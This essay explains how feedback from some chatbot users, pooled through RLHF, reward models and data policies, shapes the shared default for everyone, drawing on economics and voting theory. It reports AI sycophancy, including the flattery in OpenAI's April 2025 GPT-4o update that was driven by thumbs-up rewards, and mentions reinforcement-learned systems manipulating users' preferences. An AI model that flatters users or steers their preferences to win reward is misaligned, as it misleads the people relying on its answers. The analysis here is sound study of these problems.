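# Shared Model Weights and User Feedback: How Some Users Change an AI Model for Everyone

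## How feedback from some users changes the model that everyone uses

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one word or word-piece at a time. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes in simple terms how training sets these weights. The model tries to complete a sentence such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", at first almost at random. Training then shifts the weights slightly, and over millions of sentences the model's guesses improve.

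Everyone who uses the same version of ChatGPT gets answers from the same numbers, called the shared weights. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). A provider may offer several models at once or test a new version on a small group, but each version still serves many people from one set of weights.

Users also take part in training when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, add an emoji, or accept a suggestion, which providers collect as user feedback. Paid raters, whom the companies hire and instruct, are a separate source of judgments. When a provider retrains a model on many users' combined feedback (a pooled update), the new weights replace the old ones for everyone, including people who have never rated an answer. Reporting a factual error may therefore spare many other people the same error, but rewarding flattery may help make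 it part of the model's default behavior, which is how the model answers someone for whom it has no personal settings or history.

### From a click to a release

When a user clicks thumbs up on a ChatGPT reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar practice for Claude. When a user rates a reply, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, along with any custom style or preferences the user had set.

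Before training, the companies remove identifying details. Anthropic detaches the feedback from the user's ID and does not combine it with that person's other conversations. OpenAI built a model called Privacy Filter to detect and mask personal information in training data (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers, according to Tom's Guide's *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts*.

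This protects privacy, but it can also make a rating harder to interpret. A thumbs-up on warm praise for a short story might come from an experienced editor who agrees with the praise or from a first-time author who was hoping for it. The people training the model cannot tell which unless the conversation reveals it. A rating's hidden context is the set of facts that affect it but are missing from the training data.

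Cox found from leaked documents that OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors who read real users' prompts and rate the chatbot's replies. A contractor summarizes what the user wanted and scores four candidate answers from 1 to 7, according to Tom's Guide. The reviewers mark answers down for stock AI phrasing, a patronizing tone, too many emojis and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. They flag factual mistakes only when these are obvious, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, and one reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and are often contradictory. A user's prompt can therefore influence training even if the user never clicks anything. The contractor judges the replies instead, under instructions that may conflict with what users themselves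 would have rewarded.

These ratings cover a tiny fraction of the answers a chatbot might give, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will rate well. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and an algorithm learns from many such choices to predict how people would rate other answers. The reward model usually gives each answer a score, and a larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer. A thumbs-up doesn't compare two answers, so it suits a slightly different design, such as a model that estimates how likely an answer is to receive a thumbs-up.

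Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference training. They take pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust the chatbot to make it more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the rejected one. The preferences of the users who rated answers still end up in the weights that everyone uses.

Developers who use reward scores then apply reinforcement learning. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's version. The chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, and the training system rates them and updates the weights to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals: whether the answer is correct, whether it helps, whether it is safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.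 OpenAI says the relative weighting of these signals is one of the things that shape the final behavior.

A made-up example shows why the weighting matters so much. Suppose a frank comment on the short story scores 3 for quality and 1 for user approval, while a flattering comment scores 2 for quality and 3 for approval.

| Weighting (quality / approval) | Frank comment | Flattering comment |
|---|---|---|
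| 0.8 / 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Training pushes the model towards frankness under the first weighting and towards flattery under the second, although every score is the same in both rows. OpenAI believes something like this contributed to the flattery in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, in which an added signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the primary reward signal.

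OpenAI then evaluates the retrained model on test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, has experienced staff talk to it at length, and checks its safety. If the model looks good, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares it with the current model on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User feedback can therefore serve both as a reward signal in training and as evidence for the release. If a user preference distorted the training, it may also improve the A/B results, which would make the test a poor check on the training.

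The provider then releases the model to all users. Most providers retrain in batches, so a rating doesn't change the model immediately. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the first year after its launch in May 2024, and each combined many adjustments that the company had first tested separately. The person who wrote the short story will see no difference in the next reply and may wait weeks or months for an update. There is also no assurance that the rating will contribute to that update, since OpenAI says only that it *may* use the conversation.

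### Why a change made for one kind of prompt reaches others

When training makes a certain kind of answer more likely, such as a certain kind of short story, it adjusts weights that contributed to that answer. Many of the same weights contribute to answers on other subjects.

As a toy model, suppose the chatbot's tendency to open with praise is the sum of two numbers, one that applies whenever someone asks for comments on their work and one that applies only to fiction. Fiction writers' ratings favor praise, so training raises both numbers by 1. The tendency to praise fiction rises by 2, and the tendency to praise business plans rises by 1, even though nobody rated a comment on a business plan. Real models have far more weights and no such neat division between them, so one cannot tell in advance how widely a change will affect other prompts. The effect is usually largest on prompts that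 the model processes in similar ways to the rated ones.

Feedback also spreads through the reward model, which scores answers that no human has rated. If most of its data about praise comes from fiction writers, it will apply some of their preference to other kinds of request. The chatbot is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model.

Training would be close to useless if it improved only how the model handles the exact sentences and questions in the training data, so this generalization is not in itself a defect. But it spreads users' tastes as well as their corrections to questions nobody rated.

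Feedback from some users has a limited effect on others because a model can learn to respond differently to different prompts. With enough ratings of the right kind, it may answer a programmer tersely and a grieving person gently. But it cannot tell apart two people who type identical words and have no settings or history, because the same weights receive the same input from both.

### What users share and what each user can change

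Besides the weights, users share the provider's system prompt, a set of written instructions that the provider places before the conversation. The provider can edit it without training the model, and the edits take effect quickly. On a Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap to moderate GPT-4o's behavior for everyone, then began restoring the earlier version of the model the next day.

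Other components are specific to one person. Custom instructions are standing requests such as "keep it short" or "tell me when I am wrong". Memory is information the service carries over from earlier chats. Both add text to what the model reads and do not change the weights, so a pooled update can change how the model carries out a custom instruction that the user wrote a year ago and has not edited since. Per-user parameters are a small set of additional numbers that developers train for one person and combine with the shared weights.

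Providers offer separate settings for memory and training, which people may easily confuse because both involve a company keeping what they typed. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's memory setting under "Personalization" and its model training setting under "Data controls". Google also lists Gemini's "Memory summary" setting separately from "Keep activity". A user can let ChatGPT remember a preferred tone without contributing conversations to training, or contribute conversations with memory turned off.

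The personal components can still affect the shared ones. OpenAI's contractors reportedly see a summary of the user's memories, and Anthropic stores custom styles with the conversations that people rate. This context could help developers interpret the ratings, because a thumbs-up for a harsh critique means something different if the user asked for harshness. But if developers drop that setting before training, the rating counts in favor of harsh critiques in general.

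### One default and many users

In one respect the shared weights resemble a common resource of the most convenient kind. Fishermen on a lake leave fewer fish for each other, whereas a million questions to a chatbot leave its weights exactly as they were. (The computers that run the model do have limited capacity, but that is a separate constraint, and more computers relieve it.)

Users with different preferences conflict over the model's default behavior because it can have only one setting at a time. The default is like the thermostat in a shared office, where nobody uses up the warmth, but a person who wants 18 degrees and a person who wants 23 cannot both have their way. Users who want encouragement and users who want blunt criticism have the same conflict. Because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, a provider could in principle aim for encouragement half the time.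 That mixture would still be a single setting, and each group would get the wrong kind of answer on about half of its attempts. Custom instructions let users change this behavior for themselves if they know about the feature and can say what they want.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, offer a notation that fits this situation. They treat an AI system and its users as linked dynamical systems, in which each side's output becomes the other's input. For a chatbot with *n* users, and leaving out the random disturbances that they also allow for, this gives

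*x*(*t*+1) = *f*( *x*(*t*), *y*₁(*t*), …, *y*ₙ(*t*) )

where *x* stands for the shared weights, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for what the individual users do (including their clicks), and *f* for the provider's training procedure. One time step is one pooled update. All the users' actions enter a single new *x*, and everyone's later answers come from it. Dean and colleagues mainly discuss recommender systems, such as those that select videos, and there the software commonly learns a separate representation of each viewer's preferences. A chatbot's default has nothing of the kind. They also insist that the users change along with the system. People who have grown used to an obliging chatbot may judge the next version by that standard, and their ratings will then reflect habits that the earlier weights helped to form.

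Economists call this kind of effect an externality, which is a benefit or harm to others that a person does not take into account when acting. Error reports can benefit others. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI took ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers, combined it with further labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. The users who sent those reports each spent a little time, and most of the benefit went to other people. The short story is an example of a harmful externality. Its author enjoys the model's praise and clicks to approve it. If enough authors do the same, part of the harm falls on somebody who asks whether a business plan is sound, is told it is brilliant, and puts savings into it.

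### Whose conversations providers may use

These effects depend on whose conversations are used for training, which the providers' data policies largely determine. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* compared the main consumer services in September 2026 and found that they all train on personal users' conversations unless the user opts out, which isn't always possible.

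| Service | Training on personal accounts' chats | How to decline |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Claude | On unless the user declines | Switch off the model-improvement setting |
| Gemini | On by default | Switch off "Keep Activity" |
| Copilot | On by default for conversation activity, off for voice | Switch off "Training on conversation activity" |
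| Grok | On by default, and covers public posts on X | Uncheck the data-sharing option |
| Meta AI | On | No opt-out in the US; an objection form in the UK and EU |

Paying for a personal plan does not change the default, which OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* applies to the Free, Plus and Pro plans alike. Claude is the hardest service to classify. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic did not train on consumer chats until it rewrote its terms in August 2025, and that users then had to accept or decline by 28 September to keep using the service. Anthropic therefore describes these as chats that users have chosen to share, while Engadget groups Claude with the services that train unless users opt out.

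Opting out generally covers only future conversations and does not stop a company from training on chats that the user submits feedback on. Gemini makes this exception, as ChatGPT does. Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?* reports that with Keep Activity off, Google does not train on a person's new chats unless that person submits feedback. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists thumbs feedback as a ground for use separate from the user's general permission. Anthropic may also use conversations it flags for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. The pool of contributors therefore consists of people who left the setting on and people who switched it off but still rate answers, and the second group contributes only the conversations they rate.

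By contrast, OpenAI does not train by default on data from business accounts (ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu) or from its API, which other companies use to build on its models. It invites organizations to opt in and share feedback, evaluation data or API traffic. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same default for Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, although an employee can still release a conversation for training by pressing the thumbs button.

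The result is a participation gap, a difference between the users who give feedback and the users affected by it. Business customers generally use models from the same families as consumers do. A law firm on an enterprise plan may badly want a model that attacks weak arguments, but most of the ratings that influence how readily it does so come from people using personal accounts for other things.

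## Economic theory: benefits and costs that one user's feedback passes to others

Suppose a chatbot has one adjustable trait, the amount of praise in its comments on people's work, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (lavish). Each user *i* has an ideal setting θᵢ, but all users share one default, *x*. A user's loss from the mismatch is (*x* − θᵢ)², so a user whose ideal is 0.2 away from the default loses four times as much as one whose ideal is 0.1 away.

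Suppose also that the provider picks the *x* with the lowest total loss for the users who rate answers. That value is the average of their ideal settings, since the derivative of the total, 2Σ(*x* − θᵢ), is zero only there. Real training is more complicated, but averaging is a reasonable first approximation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds that, under simplifying assumptions, a chatbot trained on pooled comparisons serves each person exactly as well, on average, as one that answers every question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice.

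### The cost of sharing and the cost of silence

In a group of 100 users, 90 want frank comments (θ = 0) and never rate anything, while 10 want lavish praise (θ = 1) and do rate. The raters' average is 1, so training sets *x* = 1. The 10 raters lose nothing and the other 90 users lose 1 each, for a total of 90. If training used the average of all 100 users' ideal settings, *x* would be 0.1. Each of the 90 would then lose 0.01 and each of the 10 would lose 0.81, for a total of 9.

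For any *x*, the total loss splits into two parts:

Σ(*x* − θᵢ)² = Σ(*m* − θᵢ)² + *n*(*x* − *m*)²

where *m* is the average ideal setting of all *n* users. The first part is the cost of sharing one setting. It is 9 here, and no choice of *x* can reduce it. The second part is the cost of the participation gap, which is 100 × 0.9² = 81. Removing the 9 would take separate settings for different people, but the provider could remove the 81 by finding out what the silent users want.

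A low response rate does little damage by itself. If the provider asked ten users at random, their average would usually differ slightly from *m*, and the expected extra loss would be about 0.8. With ten self-selected raters, the extra loss is a hundred times as large because they all want the same thing, which the other ninety users don't want.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found a real counterpart to the 9. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, then calculated how well various shared settings would serve each of them. Even the setting with the highest total welfare would leave some people worse off than they would be with a chatbot that chose between answers at random. Everyone in the dataset had given ratings, so the data can't be used to estimate how large the 81 might be in practice.

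### Why useful feedback is scarce

The ninety could fix most of their problem by rating. This is what happens to the total as some of them start:

| Silent users who start rating | Default *x* | Total loss | Part due to the participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 74.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 25.0 | 16.0 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.0 |

The first new rater lowers the total loss by 15.5 but their own loss by only 0.17. If the effort of rating were as unpleasant as a loss of 0.2, that user would not rate, and neither would any of the other 89, for the same reason.

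Error reports have the same problem. Suppose a report takes its author 1 minute to write and saves 0.01 minute for each of 10,000 users, including the author. It saves 100 minutes in total but leaves its author 0.99 minute worse off. Economists call it free riding when people leave such work to others and enjoy the result. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), a study of coordinated action by people who supply training data, traces the analysis of this problem to Mancur Olson's work on collective action.

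Some people report errors because they are annoyed, like to help, or have an unusually large stake in the answer. These motives then determine who contributes. A user who enjoyed the model's praise may click thumbs up, while one who found it useless may close the window without rating it. Free riding makes feedback scarce and can also widen the participation gap.

In this model, a rating helps users as a whole when it moves the default, *x*, towards their average and harms them when it moves *x* away. Suppose the users' average is 0.1 and *x* is 0.5. If one more click for praise raises *x* to 0.51, the person who clicked gains about 0.01 and everyone else loses 0.82 in total. If *x* had been 0.05, a click that raised it by the same amount would have reduced the total loss.

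Wojtowicz and colleagues define a more general version of this effect, the marginal alignment externality, as the change in one person's welfare when training gives slightly more weight to a particular rater's answer to a particular question. Pooled training stops when these effects on total welfare average to zero over the training data, whereas the best possible weighting would make each of them zero. In the third row of the table, ten raters want 0 and ten want 1, so *x* = 0.5. Extra weight on a frank rating would reduce the total loss, but extra weight on a praising one would raise it by the same amount. Because these effects cancel, training leaves *x* at 0.5, with a total loss of 25 when 9 was possible.

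### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

So far the raters have been honest. Suppose ten users each report an ideal setting, and the provider averages the reports. Nine users honestly report settings that average 0.3, and the tenth user's ideal is 0.6. An honest report from the tenth user gives *x* = 0.33. Reporting 1 instead gives *x* = 0.37, which is closer to 0.6, so the tenth user's loss falls from 0.073 to 0.053. The other nine together lose an extra 0.036, nearly twice what the tenth user gains by exaggerating.

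The others may exaggerate too. If all nine want exactly 0.3 and know what the tenth is doing, they can each report 0.22 and bring *x* back to 0.3. The exaggerator then does worse than if everybody had been honest, and the provider records preferences of 0.22 and 1 when the users actually want 0.3 and 0.6.

A thumbs button doesn't record how strongly a user feels, so chatbot users would have to exaggerate in other ways, such as clicking more often. When choosing between pairs of answers, they can also exaggerate by picking the kind they favor more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to. In the model used by Wojtowicz and colleagues, someone with a mild preference picks the favored answer only somewhat more often than the other. That person always gains by picking it more often, however much they already exaggerate. The incentive disappears if everyone already picks their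 favored answer every time, because nobody can then overstate a preference. But this holds only if raters cannot affect their own weight in the average, and chatbot users do affect it when they decide how often to rate.

When answers are judged on several traits, a rater can also gain by pretending to dislike one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, shown here with trait names added for clarity. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both traits, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters report honestly, A wins because its total value to them is 1 and B's is ¾. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like brevity, A's reported total falls to ½ and B wins with ¾. The first rater then gets ¾ instead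 of ½, and the second gets 0 instead of ½.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group, no matter how many raters there are. The rater does this by claiming to strongly prefer a feature that nobody cares about but that happens to come with the answer the rater wants.

Strategic misreporting probably matters little among ordinary users. One click among millions has almost no influence, so a user has little to gain by lying, or by rating at all. Misreporting is more plausible when the pool of raters is small, or when raters are organized or paid. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites evidence that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lie on screening questions to get better-paid work. It also mentions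 the "wet bias" in weather forecasting, where a forecaster may exaggerate the chance of rain to have more influence on a combined forecast.

### Rules that make honesty pay

A median removes the incentive to exaggerate when there is only one trait. Suppose the nine users want 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the tenth again wants 0.6. The median is 0.3. It stays at 0.3 if the tenth reports 1, because the median depends on how many reports lie on each side, not how far away they are. A user above the median could shift it only by reporting a value below it, which could only move it farther from what they want. Hao and Duan credit this result to the economist Hervé Moulin. It holds whenever each person has one ideal setting and likes other settings less the farther they are from it.

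An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that the loss function used in training acts as an implicit rule for combining people's preferences. The average minimizes the sum of squared distances and the median minimizes the sum of plain distances, so a seemingly technical choice between the two also settles how much extreme reports count. (The standard method of training reward models corresponds to another voting rule, the Borda count, which also gives raters reasons to misreport.)

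In the example of 100 users, the median of everyone's ideals is 0 and the total loss is 10, slightly worse than the 9 from averaging, though all of the loss now falls on the ten who want praise. If only the raters' ideals are counted, the median is 1 and the total loss is 90, just as before, because using the median protects against false reports but doesn't correct for missing ones.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with more than one trait, any training method immune to misreporting achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare for *k* raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory. Under this theorem, when a rule can produce three or more outcomes, voters can sometimes gain by lying unless one voter decides everything.

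Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a rule that makes honesty optimal for users, using data on preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. It does very badly when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, but this pattern did not arise in their data and may be rare. Flattery might be such a case, though, because most users may mildly enjoy it while a few suffer serious harm. A sample of people comparing answers for researchers could easily miss those few.

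Kleine Buening and colleagues propose limiting the worst case by estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median for each trait, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. The gain from lying then shrinks as the number of ratings per person grows. They assume that the developer can adjust every trait independently, which seems optimistic for a chatbot, because making answers shorter can easily make them colder too. The developer also needs to link many ratings to the same person, which would be difficult for Anthropic because it detaches ratings from user IDs.

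Hao and Duan have a different solution for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a road is congested. Their platform combines workers' probability estimates, later checks them against road-sensor data, and reduces each worker's weight in proportion to the squared error. Someone who believes there is a 60% chance of congestion expects an error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.40 from reporting 1, so they can expect to lose more influence by exaggerating. Over time the platform comes to rely on the most accurate workers, which a median never does because it treats everyone alike. This approach could suit reports of factual errors, but not opinions about how much praise a short story should get, because those cannot be checked against data.

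*Users as Annotators* (2025) says that most research on incentives assumes raters under contract, and it proposes a way to weight ratings from unvetted users. The platform gives each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and uses the user's choice to judge how reliable that user's ratings are. The test may catch careless clicking, but it would also give less weight to people who knowingly prefer something about the weaker model. Here too, the provider has to decide which preferences count as mistakes.

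### What one person's data reveals about others

Economists had already studied a related externality in markets for personal data. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) starts from the fact that one person's data helps predict the behavior of similar people, which can help or harm them. A driver's location data warns other drivers about traffic, but a shopper's purchases may help a seller charge similar shoppers more. Each person weighs only their own gains and losses when deciding whether to share, so the company that collects the data doesn't have to pay for the harm to others. As the number of consumers grows, each one adds less to what the company knows, and the gap between the data's price and its value to society widens.

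*Data Trading with a Monopoly Social Network* (2020) uses a two-user example to show how such a market can fail. A platform would pay up to 1 for information about either user. The first user values privacy at ½, and so sells. Because the two users are alike, the platform can infer most of what it wants to know about the second from the first user's data. The second may value privacy highly but has little left to protect, and so sells cheaply. The second user's data also reveals information about the first, so the first can charge very little too. If the second user values privacy enough, the two users together lose more than the platform gains.

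In 2019, Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asu Ozdaglar studied a market of this kind in which many consumers value privacy to different degrees. Bergemann and colleagues describe that paper as complementary to their own and say it derives conditions under which the resulting trade in information is or is not efficient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from later work in this field that people share too much data without being ignorant or careless, because each person's data is worth little once others have disclosed theirs.

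People share too much data and too little feedback because they ignore the effects on others. One person can easily do both by leaving the training setting on and never reporting an error. Opting out is weak protection in both cases. A company can still infer things about a person who withholds data, and a user who opts out of training still gets the default that other people's ratings produced. If that user is one of the ninety, opting out also helps preserve the participation gap.

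In the data-market models, however, more data makes the company's estimates about people who share nothing more accurate. That isn't true in the example of 100 users, where the provider would still conclude that everyone wants lavish praise even if each of the ten raters rated a thousand answers.

### Coordinated action by users

Users who give no feedback could organize. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) describes data leverage, the power people have over a company that depends on their data, because they can withhold, redirect or alter it. It also describes algorithmic collective action, in which a group, even a small one, coordinates its use of that power to steer what a system learns. *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports that a group's leverage grows with participation and mentions research on strategies for raising ride-hailing prices and for getting underrepresented musicians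 more exposure on streaming services.

The table above shows why small groups might be enough. If ten of the ninety agree to rate, the total loss falls from 90 to 25, and if thirty do, 97% of the participation gap disappears. Members of an organized group would still be tempted to free ride, because each would prefer the others to do the rating. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that small groups of similar people can overcome this problem if they can punish members who don't contribute. But the users of a popular chatbot are mostly strangers who cannot see whether anyone else has rated.

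A group also needs some idea of whether its effort will work. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, give groups a way to estimate their effect from data they can observe before they risk altering their own data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) calculates limits on the success of several groups acting at once, which depend on the groups' sizes and how well their goals agree. Its experiments used classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, so the numbers may not apply to chatbots. In the simple model, two equal groups, one wanting 0 and the other wanting 1, leave *x* at 0.5 however many times they both click, so all their effort is wasted.

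Groups can use these methods for bad causes as well as good ones. Users who want praise from a model can organize as easily as those who want frankness, and the provider may not be able to tell whether a group is correcting the participation gap or creating it. Collective action also depends on the company training on the group's data, and *Test-Time Collective Action* notes that users may not control whether it does.

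### How far the commons comparison goes

In the "tragedy of the commons", herders share a pasture. Each herder gets the full value of an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so together they ruin the grass. A shared chatbot is similar in one respect, since a user who clicks to approve a flattering answer gets the full enjoyment of it while others bear almost all of the harm.

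The comparison with a shared pasture fails in most other respects. Use does not wear out the weights, so users have nothing to conserve. Herders would do better if they all grazed fewer animals, but a chatbot's users often need more people to give feedback, especially those who give none. The herders also all want more grass, whereas the ninety and the ten would disagree about the default even if nobody acted selfishly. And the pasture in the story has no manager, while a chatbot's provider decides whose ratings count and by how much.

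Useful feedback resembles what economists call a public good, something that people enjoy whether or not they helped to produce it, like street lighting. The model's default behavior is also a public good, but users disagree about what it should be, as neighbors might disagree about how bright their street should be. Users can, however, deplete the reliability of ratings. If enough people exaggerate, the provider has good reason to trust ratings less, and honest raters lose influence too.

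### What the model leaves out

The quadratic model assumes that the same mismatch causes every user the same loss. But too much praise may slightly annoy one person and lead another to lose their savings. Minimizing total loss would therefore require giving some people more weight, and ratings don't show which people. The quadratic model also assumes one level of praise for every prompt, although a real chatbot can vary it. A provider may care about revenue or growth as well as users' total loss.

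The model also assumes that each user has a definite ideal setting and that ratings reveal it. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people's answers in rating tasks often reflect no real preference at all. If so, averages and medians of those answers would reveal very little about what users want. Even when a user does have a definite preference, satisfying it may not be in their interest. For example, someone who wants lavish praise may be better off without it.

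Finally, the ideal settings are fixed in the model, but real users' preferences change. Dean and colleagues warn that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning can manipulate their viewers' preferences while maximizing reward. Suppose the ninety get used to lavish praise and their ideal setting drifts from 0 to 0.5. With *x* still at 1, the total loss falls from 90 to 22.5, even though the chatbot is as flattering as before. This is a large improvement under the formula, but the ninety might well have refused the change if asked beforehand.

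## Voting theory: what pooled training does with conflicting preferences

In the averaging model, each user reports an ideal setting. Reward models usually learn from less informative data, a long list of choices between two answers. Even if the people who made those choices disagree, training gives each answer a single score. Under simple conditions, these scores rank the answers by a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century.

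### From choices to scores

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives an exact formula for turning the gap between two scores *r* into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( *r*(A) − *r*(B) ), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Elo chess ratings use the same model, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*.

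Training looks for the scores with the lowest total loss. Each comparison adds this amount to the total:

−ln σ( *r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) )

A comparison adds 0.13 to the training loss if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore raises the scores of answers that people chose, until raising them further would increase the loss on some comparisons more than it reduces it on others.

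Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% prefer B. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual share, which requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 between the two answers' scores. Raters who all mildly prefer A, but pick B by mistake 30% of the time, would produce the same gap. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion.

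### Borda count in place of majority rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when hidden context, such as the rater's identity, influences people's choices, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. If there are only two answers, the one with more support therefore gets the higher score, but the majority's favorite can lose when there are three or more.

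The proof is short. At the lowest possible loss, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference to the total. This gives one condition for every answer A:

Σ σ( *r*(A) − *r*(B) ) = Σ (share of people who prefer A to B)

Both sums run over all the other answers B. The left side is how often the model predicts that A will win, and the right side is how often A actually wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answers with more actual wins must have higher scores. Halpern and colleagues trace this condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

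Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the theorem with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. A color earns a point each time someone prefers it to another color, so red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Blue would beat either of the other colors in a head-to-head vote because three of the five people rank it first, but red gets the highest reward.

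Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these five people shows how this happens:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first color | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |

Only the gaps between scores matter, so the model has two free numbers to match three percentages. It cannot match them all, so it matches each color's average win percentage instead. Everyone prefers red to green, which raises red's score so much that the model predicts red will also beat blue, although most people prefer blue to red.

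Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure because they think a majority's first choice should win. But all five people rank red first or second, while two rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favors broadly accepted answers over those with a narrower but more devoted following, and mention the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. When very different people have to share a default, an answer that few of them dislike may be a reasonable choice.

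Green's influence is harder to defend. Nobody ranks green first, yet blue would have won by three votes to two if the provider had never asked about green. Adding a second shade of green, which everyone ranks next to the first, would raise red's average win rate from 70% to 80% and leave blue's at 60%. Language models often produce such near-duplicates because they can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that standard reward training is not robust to them. The default may therefore depend partly on which answers the provider happened to generate for comparison.

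A small change in data preparation can also change the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers have several people judge the same pair of answers, keep only the majority's verdict, and fit the reward model to those verdicts. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, and blue wins under it. User feedback seldom allows this procedure, because it needs several judgments of each pair and users mostly rate answers in their own conversations, which nobody else has seen.

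### Why strong preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. If an answer moves from the middle of someone's ranking to the top, its count rises by the same amount however much that person cares.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Suppose the information slightly annoys 80% of users, who lose 1 point of benefit each, and shows the other 20% how they can afford college, so they gain 10 points each. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of 1.2 points per user, but users vote against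 it 80 to 20.

A majority can also lose even if its members care more than the minority, when their favorite answer divides people. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which answers had values between 0 and 1. Everyone agreed about the answers below 0.8. The answers above 0.8 were worth twice their stated value to half of the people and nothing to the other half, so their average value was still the highest. The fitted scores followed the Borda count and were lower for these divisive answers.

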